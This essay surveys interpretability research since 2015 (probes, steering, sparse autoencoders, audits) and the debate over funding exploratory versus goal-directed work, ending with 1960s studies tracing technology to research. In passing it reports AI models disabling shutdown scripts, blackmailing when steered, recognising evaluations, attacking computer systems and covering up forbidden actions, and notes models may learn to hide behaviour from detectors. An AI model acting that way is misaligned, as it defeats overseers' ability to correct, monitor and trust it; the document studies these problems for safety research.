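# Which interpretability findings ended up serving AI safety, and what that says about how to fund the research

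## Interpretability research since 2015 and the tools it has produced

Interpretability is the study of how a neural network turns its input into its output. Developers choose a large AI model's training data and training method, but nobody writes the steps by which the finished model answers a question, so researchers have to work them out afterwards. Many hope this will make AI safer, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls the assumption that understanding brings safety largely untested. After about ten years of work, there is enough evidence to ask which findings developers now use for safety, and whether anyone could have predicted which ones. Google, for instance, runs small detectors on the internal numbers of its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues,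 2026) credits the simplest version of the method to a 2016 paper by Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio that was not about cyberattacks. Funders would like to know how typical this case is, because researchers disagree about how closely to tie a project to a stated problem from the start.

### A question inside a language model

*The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, uses the example question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" A language model first splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer does arithmetic on them, mixes in information from other tokens, and passes a new list for every token to the next layer. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's list into a probability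 for each possible next token, and ideally "Austin" is among the most probable.

The lists of numbers in the middle are the activations. They exist only while the model processes a particular text, and a different text produces different ones. The weights are the numbers that the layers use in their arithmetic. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same until somebody changes the model.

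A researcher with full access to a model can record every activation, change any of them and run the same sentence again, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. Interpreting the activations is the hard part, because the list of activations for "Dallas" at a middle layer may hold thousands of unlabeled numbers.

### Tools for reading and changing a model

A probe is a small classifier that detects some property of a text from a model's activations. To make one, a researcher runs labelled examples through the model (questions about geography and questions about other things, for example), records the activations at one layer, and fits the classifier to predict the labels. Using a probe takes little extra computation because the model computes the activations anyway and the classifier is small.

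A steering vector is a list of numbers that a researcher adds to or subtracts from the activations while the model runs. Researchers commonly make one by averaging the activations over texts with some property and subtracting the average over texts without it. Adding a vector made from texts about California might make the model more likely to answer the Dallas question with Sacramento. Safety researchers are more interested in properties such as honesty.

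Single neurons are hard to interpret because most of them respond to many unrelated words and concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that addresses this by representing an activation as a few active "features" from a much larger set. It learns to do this by reconstructing the original activation from those features. People or other AI models then look at the texts that activate a feature and try to give it a name, such as "Texas". Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its mid-sized models, and Amodei suspects that even a small model contains a billion concepts or more. Researchers can also turn a feature up by hand, which is another way to steer a model. When Anthropic did this with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

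A circuit is a set of connected parts in a network that together carry out an identifiable computation. For the Dallas question, Amodei describes a feature for Dallas switching on a feature for Texas, which then combines with a feature for "capital" to switch on "Austin". A researcher can test such a claim by blocking the Texas step and checking whether the answer changes.

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer uses, some knowledge or ability. A developer might want to remove what a model knows about making pathogens while keeping harmless knowledge, such as that Dallas is in Texas and Austin is the state's capital. Training a model to refuse is a weaker measure, because the knowledge remains available to anyone who gets around the refusal.

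An alignment audit, usually done before release, investigates whether a model has goals or behaviours that its developer did not want. Auditors observe the model in staged situations and may also examine its activations for information that does not appear in its written output. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool for examining activations by turning them into English text, and reports that the company used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

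A developer can attempt both unlearning and audits without looking inside the model. Retraining can suppress knowledge, and an auditor can learn a lot by asking the model questions. When a safety tool works in either area, someone therefore has to check what the findings about internals added before counting it as a success for interpretability.

### A short chronology

- From about 2013 to 2018, researchers who worked on image classifiers drew pictures of what single neurons respond to, along with saliency maps, which mark the pixels that an answer depends on most.
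- From 2016 to 2020, researchers in natural language processing trained probes on language models to see what they could recover about grammar and sentence structure.
- From 2020 to 2022, Chris Olah and colleagues, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, searched for circuits, and moved from image models to language models in 2021.
- From 2023 to 2025, Anthropic and a number of other groups trained sparse autoencoders on larger and larger language models.
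- From 2023 to 2026, overlapping with the work on autoencoders, researchers developed steering, Google DeepMind built probes for a deployed product, and Anthropic trained models to describe activations in ordinary English.

These dates mark when a topic drew the most attention, but the ideas are often older. Barez and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders build on work on sparse coding from the 1990s. Geoffrey Hinton was writing in 1986 about how networks spread a concept over many units. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, note that popular guides to the subject often start their reading lists on language models in 2021 or 2022, which leaves out most of the probing period. To credit the right research for a working tool, people will often have to read further back than the tool's builders did.

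### What "interpretability" and "mechanistic interpretability" mean

Interpretability, broadly defined, covers any attempt to explain how a model behaves. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the work by goal. Some researchers build models that are simple enough to read directly, such as decision trees. Others use tools such as saliency maps to explain why a model made one particular decision. Mechanistic interpretability, as the paper defines it, studies a model's internal mechanisms to explain how it solves a whole class of problems.

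That last group includes two approaches. In reverse engineering, a researcher takes the network apart and then tries to work out what each part does. Sparse autoencoders are naturally suited to this. In the other approach, the researcher starts with a human concept, such as deception, and looks for whatever in the network corresponds to it. Probes are usually used this way. The second approach is quicker if the concept is already known, but it will not find anything that nobody thought to look for.

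Other people use "mechanistic" differently. Olah coined the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" around 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which were then losing credibility. Saphra and Wiegreffe find that it has since taken on four meanings. The narrow technical meaning requires a claim about causes inside the network, while the broad technical meaning covers any description of a model's internals. The narrow cultural meaning covers any work from the community that grew up around Olah's research and online forums on AI risk. The broad cultural meaning covers all interpretability research.

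Whether Google's detectors count as mechanistic interpretability depends on the definition. An ordinary probe shows that some information is present in a model's activations but not that the model uses it, so the probe is not mechanistic under the narrow technical meaning. Barez and colleagues would count it only after someone had intervened on the model along the direction the probe found. Under the broad technical meaning, it counts without that step. It also counts under the narrow cultural meaning, because Neel Nanda, one of the best-known members of the mechanistic community, is an author of the Gemini paper, even though probing is about four years older than the phrase "mechanistic interpretability". People who agree on all these facts could still disagree about whether mechanistic interpretability has produced a safety tool.

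Activation patching means copying activations from one run of a model into another to see what changes. In a 2022 guide to the field, Nanda classed it as mechanistic and credited it to the paper that introduced ROME, a method for editing facts in a model, yet classed ROME itself as non-mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe add that other researchers had applied patching to neural networks two years before ROME. With labels this loose, the broad sense of "interpretability" is better for tracing where tools came from, because it does not assign credit according to the researchers' community.

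### Who does the work and who pays for it

Mechanistic interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds within five years, according to Robert Wiblin's introduction to a podcast interview with Nanda. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* was written by a fair cross-section of the field, with authors from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, universities including MIT, Harvard, Northeastern and Tel Aviv, non-profits such as EleutherAI and FAR AI, and the start-up Goodfire. Many newcomers arrive through MATS, a training programme that has run since 2021 and takes people from outside machine learning.

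AI companies have direct access to their own models' weights and activations, which most interpretability methods need and which money alone does not buy. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) observes that outsiders often lack this access to the most powerful models, which cause the most worry. An academic can invent a method on a small public model, but only the developer of a closed model can run the method on it. A finding may therefore be made at one institution and used at another years later, with no grant or project connecting the two.

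AI companies pay for their own interpretability teams, and investors have taken an interest. The Information (2026), in *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup*, reported that OpenAI's leaders spoke several times with Goodfire, which Anthropic backs, while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches. The talks are a sign of demand, but they don't show that the tools would have explained the breaches.

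Outside the companies, philanthropy is a large source of funding. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a running table of donors, puts the 2025 giving of Coefficient Giving (until recently Open Philanthropy) at $400 million over 226 grants, and that of Schmidt Sciences at $10 million over 27. Those sums cover all of AI safety, and the table does not list interpretability separately. In 2026 Schmidt Sciences invited proposals of $300,000 to $1 million each specifically for interpretability methods that detect deceptive behaviour in language models or steer models away from it. Governments have also funded research. DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, started a programme on explainable AI in 2017.

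### Why so many papers name safety as their motive

Researchers may cite safety as the reason both for building a detector for cyberattack requests and for studying how a tiny network adds numbers. This is partly because many researchers sincerely believe that if a model could learn to deceive, its answers would be poor evidence about its aims, and someone would have to look inside it. Amodei makes this argument at length, and it is reasonable. But it supports studying model internals in general and doesn't help in choosing between these two projects, so it can appear in the introduction to almost any paper in the field.

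Funding and community matter too. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe how people worried about catastrophic risk from AI entered the field around 2021 and brought charitable grants. They say established language researchers then adopted the newcomers' vocabulary, partly because that was where the students and funding were. Barez and colleagues also list scientific curiosity as a separate motive. A paper's introduction can cite both curiosity and safety.

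Journals and conferences don't require papers to demonstrate a practical use either. Orgad and colleagues complain that reviewers accept papers for a new method alone and may dismiss practical work as mere engineering. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers were flagged by at least one reviewer as not actionable enough. That figure is hard to interpret. The workshop's theme should have attracted more practical papers, which suggests that the share elsewhere is higher, but it also prompted reviewers to look for this problem, and one complaint was enough to count a paper.

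A stated motive is thus weak evidence of what kind of project a paper reports, and what the researchers chose to measure is better evidence. Schmidt Sciences also used what projects measure to decide what it would fund. Its 2026 call excludes, for example, work on new training objectives for sparse autoencoders unless the applicants also test whether the result improves monitoring or steering.

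## Two views of how interpretability research should be funded

Schmidt Sciences took a side in an argument about how researchers should choose what to work on by insisting on a practical test. Goal-directed researchers start from a stated practical problem and measure themselves by progress on it. Exploratory researchers want to understand something and follow whatever looks promising, with no fixed application in view. A funder with money for one more grant might have to choose between a team that wants to stop models from behaving better when they detect that they are being evaluated and a team that is curious about how a chatbot represents its own character.

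This disagreement is separate from the one about how much of a network anyone can hope to understand, though people often confuse them. Ambitious interpretability aims to fully reverse-engineer how a network works. Pragmatic interpretability uses whatever works, on a model's internals or its behaviour, to solve stated safety problems. Explorers tend to like the ambitious programme, but the two preferences don't always go together. Leo Gao of OpenAI wants complete understanding and also wants strict numerical measures of progress towards it. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic has produced some of the field's more practical results by trying things out on a new model until he found something interesting.

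### The case for exploration

Richard Ngo, a safety researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, made the boldest argument for curiosity-driven research. He was commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was becoming more goal-directed. Ngo wrote that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will change the world. Newton could not have done so for mechanics, nor Darwin for evolution, especially before they had worked out their theories. Ngo also thinks that asking for such predictions does damage, because researchers who consider only plans that could have an impact within ten years feel short of time and drift away from the open-ended questions that lead to deep results.

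Newton and Darwin, though, are famous because their curiosity led to great discoveries, and a funder has to pay for the equally curious people who find nothing as well. Ngo's argument is also about the greatest discoveries, and there may not have been one in interpretability yet. If every safety tool so far turned out to come from goal-directed projects, Ngo could still be right that curiosity will lead to the next discovery on Darwin's scale, but the argument would be less useful for choosing among ordinary grants.

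The reasons Gao (2025) gives in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* also apply to less ambitious work. A programmer without a debugger looks for a fault by making the program print values, and each run gives only a little information, some of it misleading. A debugger can pause the program and display what is in it, and the programmer often sees at once that several assumptions were wrong, including some they hadn't realised they were making. Gao expects looking inside a model to help in the same way when two explanations predict the same behaviour. For example, a scheming model, which hides its real aims until it can act on them, might answer every test question just as an honest model would.

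Gao's other reason is that understanding should outlast the models it came from. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, will probably look very different from current models. Someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of telling whether it will work on the next system, or at least of getting some warning before it fails. Gao compares working without this understanding to changing likely-looking settings in broken software until it runs.

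The debugger analogy explains well how valuable success would be, but it doesn't help much in estimating how likely success is. Debuggers work because people designed the programming language and named the variables, and nobody did that for a neural network. Gao accepts that full understanding may be impossible but argues that the value of success justifies the risk.

Gao still wants the field to measure its progress. One proposed measure takes a written explanation of when a feature activates, predicts the feature's activations from the explanation alone, and puts the predictions into the model in place of the real values. If the explanation is right, the model should perform as well as before. Another disables everything outside a circuit and checks whether the model still shows the behaviour the circuit is meant to explain. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest versions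 of such tests, so researchers use weaker versions and try to make them stricter.

The weaker measures show some progress. In 2022, researchers explained how a small language model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Their circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between words, and each head had 64 channels. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, under a slightly stricter test. The comparison favours the newer work, as Gao partly concedes, because the team trained new models to be simple inside, while the 2022 researchers studied an existing model. These measures would show a funder whether ambitious work is progressing, but not whether it is progressing towards anything a safety team could use.

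A commenter on Gao's essay argued that if a developer uses a detector of bad behaviour to decide how to train a model, the model may learn to hide the behaviour instead of dropping it. Deeper understanding might let the developer find and correct the cause, and it might also be harder to fool. The commenter likes pragmatic work but expects this problem to limit its usefulness.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) makes a more surprising argument for the ambitious programme, that networks are simpler than most of its supporters had thought. Nick Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, re-examines a neuron in an early image model that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Cammarata thinks it responds to a V shape found in both, and that many researchers were wrong to take neurons like this as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. That interpretation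 is why they trained sparse autoencoders to unpack the concepts. Almost none of the neurons in that model's last layer were easy to interpret. With ordinary improvements to the design and no change in the model's size or training data, Cammarata reports that 99–100% of them are easy to interpret.

Not all researchers accept this. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Cammarata calls the claim a working hypothesis. If it holds, ambitious interpretability becomes much cheaper. That would matter to a funder, though it would leave open how useful the results would be for safety.

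Lindsey's way of working is the best practical example of exploration. Nanda and colleagues, who recommend a different approach, explain that Lindsey's small team at Anthropic starts with an interesting question or a strange behaviour, then probes, steers and tries things until it works out what is going on. Lindsey finds measurable tasks of little help until the end, when the team uses one as a check, and is wary of concentrating on them. The team's work on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use.

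Another of the team's projects, led by Christina Lu, started from the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chatbot plays. The researchers spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal before they noticed that the direction along which the activations varied most seemed to correspond to being the Assistant. They could then test whether holding the model at a high value along that direction would make it harder to trick into breaking its rules, without making it less capable. By this account, the project might have produced nothing if the team had insisted on a task at the start.

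Nanda and colleagues think the team succeeds because its members have good judgement about which leads to pursue and are among the first to look inside each new Anthropic model, when there is plenty left to discover. A graduate student exploring an old public model has less left to find and usually lacks the team's experience. Lindsey's record is therefore better evidence for letting a few well-placed teams explore than for funding exploration in general.

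### The case for starting from a problem

Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, argued in a 2023 series of posts called *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* that people should judge an interpretability tool by whether it helps an engineer do something useful, and compare it with other ways of doing the same thing. Researchers could, for example, plant a known flaw in a network and see whether the tool helps anyone find it. A persuasive picture of what a neuron responds to would not count for much on its own.

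Google DeepMind's team later reached a similar view, and its December 2025 essay thanks Casper among those who held it earlier. The team had been trying to reverse-engineer networks. It now starts from a "North Star", a goal that would be a real step towards AGI going well, and looks for a proxy task, something measurable on today's models that stands in for that goal. If the North Star is to stop future models from acting differently when tested, the proxy task might be to suppress this behaviour in a current model that shows it. Nanda and colleagues suggest checking the choice of task by asking whether success would make you believe you had made progress on the real goal.

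This still leaves room for research aimed at understanding, because the task can be to test a prediction. For example, if a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should make the model comply. The team will not accept a check phrased only in the field's own terms. Showing that a vector changes how often a model resorts to blackmail is better evidence than showing that a feature seems to have the right name and some effect.

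This scheme allows exploration, with a time limit. The team aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is working, and recommends that researchers who reach the limit look for a task that would test their insights. If they can't find one, they should normally drop the project or take a single extension with its own deadline. The team also recommends exploring in realistic settings, such as worrying behaviour in deployed models, and holding projects on toy models or very small language models to a higher standard, because quirks of a tiny network may not carry over to a large one.

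Researchers should also try the simplest methods first. In one of the team's examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems and had been warned that it would be shut down if it asked for the next problem before finishing them all. It could disable the shutdown script, and sometimes did, even when the instructions asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers began by reading the model's written reasoning before it acted, rather than examining its activations. The model appeared to be confused about which instruction mattered more. When they told it that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied, so they didn't need an interpretability method. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even with this clarification, so the explanation doesn't cover every model.

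The most persuasive part of the essay is about the team's own mistakes. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged them by how accurately they could reproduce a model's activations from a small number of features. Accuracy improved, but nobody could say what a given amount of remaining error meant, or how small it had to be before the tool was useful. Six months after Anthropic's 2023 paper *Towards Monosemanticity* got them interested in the method, the researchers felt they had learned little about whether it would give them a readable version of any activation. They learned far more by trying it on practical tasks. The results on several were disappointing, and the team then made the method a lower priority. The researchers now call their choices in that period significant tactical errors.

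Researchers don't often say this about their own work, so it deserves some weight. But it is also a hindsight judgement about how a different 2024 would have gone, made by people explaining a new strategy. The practical tests required sparse autoencoders, which somebody had to build first. The episode most directly supports testing earlier, which Lindsey's explorers could do without choosing a goal in advance.

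### Where the two sides actually disagree

Ngo complained that much of AI safety no longer even aspired to solve the problem. Rohin Shah, who works on safety at Google DeepMind, replied that almost all progress in the world comes from modest improvements. He thinks many people simply believe such improvements can greatly reduce the risk, and that work such as monitoring a model's written reasoning could prevent a catastrophe.

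Ngo then separated science from engineering. Ngo thought science might explain something fundamental about intelligence, and if it succeeded, people would know in advance that a safety method would work. Engineering might also reduce the risk, but only with luck, and it could backfire. Shah pointed out that Ngo's "engineering" covers a lot of what most people call science, including much academic research. Shah also gave any part of the field at least a 10% chance of making things worse, but still expected the field as a whole to help.

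The history of interpretability can help with part of this by showing whether small improvements have added up to working tools. But Ngo worries that those tools may fail against AI much more capable than any that exists, and the history can't show whether they will.

Shah disagrees with Gao about what "full understanding" could mean. If it means that one person could answer any question about a model, Shah considers it unattainable, because the model has absorbed more detail about the world than a person can hold in mind. Even if the person only had to answer one question at a time, with unlimited time, a perfect answer would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it, which brings all the detail back. Gao could settle for answers that are much more reliable than those of pragmatic methods, but not perfect. Shah used to be more hopeful about this, but networks make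 it hard in practice. For instance, when a researcher disables one part, other parts can compensate, so the result is confusing. Shah also questions why an aim reduced this far should still be called ambitious.

This objection applies strongly to the slogan but much less to the research. Shah likes most of the ambitious projects, wants them in the overall mix of research, and thinks many of their directions are more likely to carry over to very different AI systems. The two views may differ little on what to fund.

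The DeepMind team is similarly cautious in answering the charge of trading breakthroughs for quick wins. Nanda and colleagues say that this might be true, that the team disagrees internally about how much it matters, and that some of the field should do undirected basic science. Their claim is about where the next researcher or grant should go. They expect the field to have too much curiosity-driven work because researchers enjoy it, so they would move people away from it until the balance improves. They also say that researchers can treat the two-week limit as a time to reconsider, and continue if they see signs of progress.

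This makes the dispute harder to settle from history than it looks. If exploratory projects produced most of the useful findings, that might be because most projects were exploratory, so successes have to be compared with attempts. Even if exploration had a higher success rate, that rate would be an average over past projects, and the next project could do worse if others have already taken the good ideas.

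Another objection is that researchers can end up pursuing a proxy task instead of the understanding it was meant to test. A lie detector that catches a model only when the model more or less writes "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark and miss every strategic lie. Nanda and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and recommend continuing to ask how success on the task might not mean progress toward the North Star, and replacing the task when it doesn't.

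Some tasks are dangerous to use as targets. When Lindsey's team steered a model towards thinking it was in real use, the model blackmailed more often, which suggested that the steering had uncovered something. A team that set out to maximise blackmail would have learned nothing, since there are many ways to make a model behave badly. A commenter on the DeepMind essay also worried that a contest held on current models could favour a method that is about to stop working. For example, researchers can often extract a secret by writing the first words of the model's answer and letting it continue. This works well today, but a more capable model may detect it. Gao's measures have a similar problem, as Gao expects researchers to find flaws in them and need new ones.

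### The case for spending the money elsewhere

Some critics think the money both camps are arguing over should have gone to other safety work. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's 2023 essay *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* examined the reasons people gave for expecting interpretability to reduce risk, such as auditing models for deception, and found nearly all of them weak. Segerie thought preventing deception looked more workable than detecting it inside a network.

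Segerie later reviewed the essay and withdrew part of this. Some of the claims no longer held, and sparse autoencoders and new ways of steering models had made the field look more promising, although Segerie stood by the essay's advice on priorities. The retraction shows that sceptics can revise their views in response to evidence. But that evidence changes quickly, and DeepMind's team later downgraded sparse autoencoders.

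Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has been more consistent. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), he and Laura Hiscott argued that a large model may be too complex to explain briefly enough for a person to understand, and that a decade of promising methods had mostly disappointed. In a comment on the DeepMind essay, Hendrycks called the outcome entirely foreseeable and blamed a culture of "genius worship" for the ambitious programme's long dominance.

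Hendrycks does support some research on model internals. The 2025 article recommends studying and controlling broad patterns of activity across many neurons, which counts as interpretability in the wide sense. If probes and steering vectors turn out to be the useful tools, Hendrycks can fairly claim to have been right about circuits, but anyone who opposed all spending on internals would have been wrong. Another commenter argued that researchers should leave the field, or at least consider it, because policy work to slow AI down was more urgent than anything they could do in the time left.

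### What laboratories and funders did

A year after DeepMind's announcement, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had also changed direction. The team had mainly pursued a long-term plan to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the previous year, it had moved towards work likely to help safety either immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

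One reason is that models' written reasoning may become less informative. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If so, anyone who relies on reading what a model writes will miss more of what it does, so Lindsey wants better monitoring of activations. The other reason is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time. The team is keeping some basic science on how models think and how they generalise from their training.

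Lindsey's reasons for the switch are mostly about new problems, so it does not clearly amount to a second laboratory admitting that exploration had failed. A team can sensibly spend ten years learning about networks and then turn to applications once it has the tools and faces an emergency. The switch would look much the same whether the earlier work had been essential or a waste, so judging that work requires checking which of the older findings the new projects use.

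OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that will assess the company's models and safeguards with access to internal resources. Goodfire's researchers will analyse model internals to help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's staff, and will publish findings as they go. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Mowshowitz also relays a report that OpenAI had approached Goodfire about buying it, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable if it wasn't bought.

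The assignment is among the most goal-directed work in interpretability, but practical need was not the only attraction. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* (2026) reported that during the talks OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, which is some of the most exploratory in the field.

Philanthropic funders have asked for a mixture. In February 2025 Coefficient Giving invited proposals in 21 areas of technical AI safety and expected to spend about $40 million. The areas included monitoring activations and applying knowledge of model internals to practical problems. They also included toy models, which DeepMind's team later told exploratory researchers to avoid unless they had an especially convincing goal. The 2026 call from Schmidt Sciences was stricter.

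Governments have tended to include interpretability in larger programmes. The UK's AI Security Institute started its Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million and listed interpretability alongside theoretical subjects such as computational complexity and game theory. In the same month, the US government's AI Action Plan recommended that DARPA lead a programme on interpretability, control and robustness, partly because the armed forces can't easily rely on unpredictable systems. Such calls and plans are evidence of what funders hoped for, but not of which applications won or whether the winners did what they had proposed.

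### What each view predicts

A test of these views is fair only if each one implies something that the record could contradict. If exploration works best, the findings behind today's safety tools should mostly come from people who were not working on the problems those tools address. If goal-directed work is better, the findings should come from projects that tested their methods on a practical task, and they should be put to use sooner. If the sceptics are right, a developer should lose little by doing without the findings about model internals.

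The period since 2015 is short, so a count made in 2026 will miss discoveries that take a decade to become useful. A finding from 2024, for example, has had only two years to reach a product. This omission favours the goal-directed side. Such a count mostly cannot test Ngo's and Gao's larger claims, about rare breakthroughs and about AI systems that do not exist yet, and the table leaves them out.

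| | Exploration works best | Goal-directed work is better | The money belongs elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Origins** | Most tools rest on findings from projects that set out to understand something and had no such use in view | Most tools rest on findings from work on the same practical problem or a similar one | Tools work about as well without findings about internals |
| **Delays** | Several years, often with different people making the finding and the tool | A year or two, often within one team | Experiments pile up, but few lead to use on real models |
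| **Failures** | Many dead ends, outweighed by a few findings that many tools share | Exploratory dead ends last longer, because no practical test ends them | Both kinds of project often lose to simple baselines such as prompting |

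## How earlier studies traced useful technology back to research

In the 1960s, American officials were arguing about the value of curiosity-driven research, and two government agencies paid researchers to settle the matter by counting its contributions to useful technology. Backward tracing works from a technology, such as a missile or a heart operation, to the research it drew on. Forward tracing works from a sample of papers or grants to what became of each one. Both agencies chose backward tracing, but they got nearly opposite answers.

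### Project Hindsight and TRACES

The US Defense Department spent about $10 billion on science and technology between 1945 and 1963 and wanted to know what the money had bought. *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) reports the resulting study. Teams of military and civilian specialists examined 20 weapons and other pieces of equipment, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a howitzer, a torpedo and a transport aircraft. Where they could, they compared each one with the older equipment that had done the same job and listed the advances that only the newer one used. They then asked the engineers where each new idea had come from and interviewed the people named, continuing until they reached whoever had thought of it first.

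The teams called each step in such a chain a "research or exploratory development event", meaning a new idea and the first work to test it. They documented 710 events, which they thought was a third to a half of what a fuller search would have found. They classed 91% as technology and 9% as science, and 61% aimed to meet a specific weapon requirement. They found very little sign of recent undirected basic research, which they described as research done to extend knowledge rather than solve an assigned problem.

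The National Science Foundation, which funds a lot of undirected research at American universities, commissioned its own study, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (TRACES, 1968), from the Illinois Institute of Technology. TRACES covered five innovations: the contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, the magnetic ferrites used in early computer memory, and matrix isolation, a laboratory technique for trapping unstable molecules. About 70% of the events it traced came from "non-mission" research, done for the sake of knowledge. About 20% came from research with a practical mission, and 10% from development.

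Much of the disagreement comes from how far back each group looked. The Hindsight teams mostly stopped at 1945, although they accepted some science from as early as 1935. Most of the weapons dated from the late 1950s and early 1960s, so the teams were usually looking back 15 or 20 years. By their own figures, this was long enough for directed basic research, which took a median of nine years to reach a weapon, but too short for some undirected research, which took 20 years or more. The TRACES researchers went back as far as the 1850s. They began the history of ferrites with work on crystal chemistry in 1895, more than 50 years before computers gave the materials a commercial use.

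The TRACES figures allow a rough estimate of the window's effect. Twenty years before an innovation, 70% of its non-mission events had happened, but only 38% of its mission-oriented ones. If the researchers had used a twenty-year window, and if development mostly came late, non-mission research would have made up about half of all events instead of 70%. With a ten-year window, it would have made up about 40%. The window therefore explains a large part of the gap between the two studies, but not all of it.

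Comparing each weapon with its predecessor shortened the window further, because science used in both weapons wasn't counted. Sherwin and Isenson reported in their 1967 *Science* summary of *Project Hindsight* that only 10% of the innovations in the newer weapons had existed when engineers designed the older ones. That figure is partly a result of leaving out what the two weapons had in common, so it is weaker evidence for the value of recent work than it seems. The study's leaders suggested that someone could go back in larger steps, for example by comparing a military radio from 1966 with one from 1916, but warned that this would be much harder because almost every component had changed.

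The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering acknowledged this. It described undirected science as immensely valuable over 50 years or more, and noted that engineers had learned this science at university. The study did not count that learning, or the uses of Newton's laws, Maxwell's equations and Ohm's law in these weapons, as events. The office said that counting those uses would give a far larger number than 710.

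The definition of an event also gave each one equal weight, so the invention of the transistor counted no more than an improvement in the steel for a howitzer. The office defended this by pointing out that a transistor would have been useless in a missile's computer if the capacitors had still been large and leaky. This is a good argument that the missile needed both parts, but it doesn't show that they were equally important, because the transistor had many uses beyond that missile.

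The two studies also classified research differently. Hindsight counted basic research as undirected only if it was not clearly part of a larger programme run by an agency with a practical mission. A curiosity-driven physicist's work on a military programme could therefore be classed as directed, while TRACES, which classified research by motive, could have called the same work non-mission. This difference matters for the science most widely used in the weapons, which included information theory, inertial guidance, rocket propellants and transistors. Most of the research behind it was independent of any particular weapon, but the people guiding it knew in detail what problems the engineers had. Jack Lindsey's exploratory team at Anthropic is in much the same position, and neither side of the present argument can easily cite such work as support.

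Finally, the groups chose different kinds of technology. The Hindsight teams mostly studied improved versions of existing weapons, which one would expect to depend on engineering. The TRACES researchers picked technologies that had been entirely new, which are more likely to have started with a scientific discovery. So each study could be right about its own cases.

Both sponsors got findings they could use. The Defense Department learned that it had directly paid for 85% of the events, although it had provided only about 60% of the relevant national spending. The National Science Foundation, whose staff worked closely with the TRACES researchers, learned that most innovation depended on the kind of research it funded. According to the journalist Daniel Greenberg, an early draft of the Hindsight findings called the contribution of recent undirected science "very small". After the foundation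 and the White House science office expressed concern, the published version said that recent science had contributed most when it was "oriented".

Anyone tracing interpretability research also has to choose how far back to look, and should do so before seeing the results. Starting in 2020, for example, would leave out the 2016 paper on probes that Google's Gemini team credits, while setting no start date could give the credit to the statisticians who invented the classifiers that probes use. It would also be sensible to report whether a different start date changes the answer.

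### Heart and lung medicine

In 1976, Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps published the best-known study tracing medical advances back to the research behind them. They asked doctors to vote for the most important advances of the previous 30 years in treating heart and lung disease, and took the top ten, which included open-heart surgery and drugs for high blood pressure. With more than a hundred consultants, they went through thousands of papers and picked out 529 that had been essential to these advances. In 41% of these papers, the researchers had shown no interest in a clinical problem at the time. Comroe and Dripps classed 62% of the 529 papers as basic research, and supporters of basic research quoted that figure for decades.

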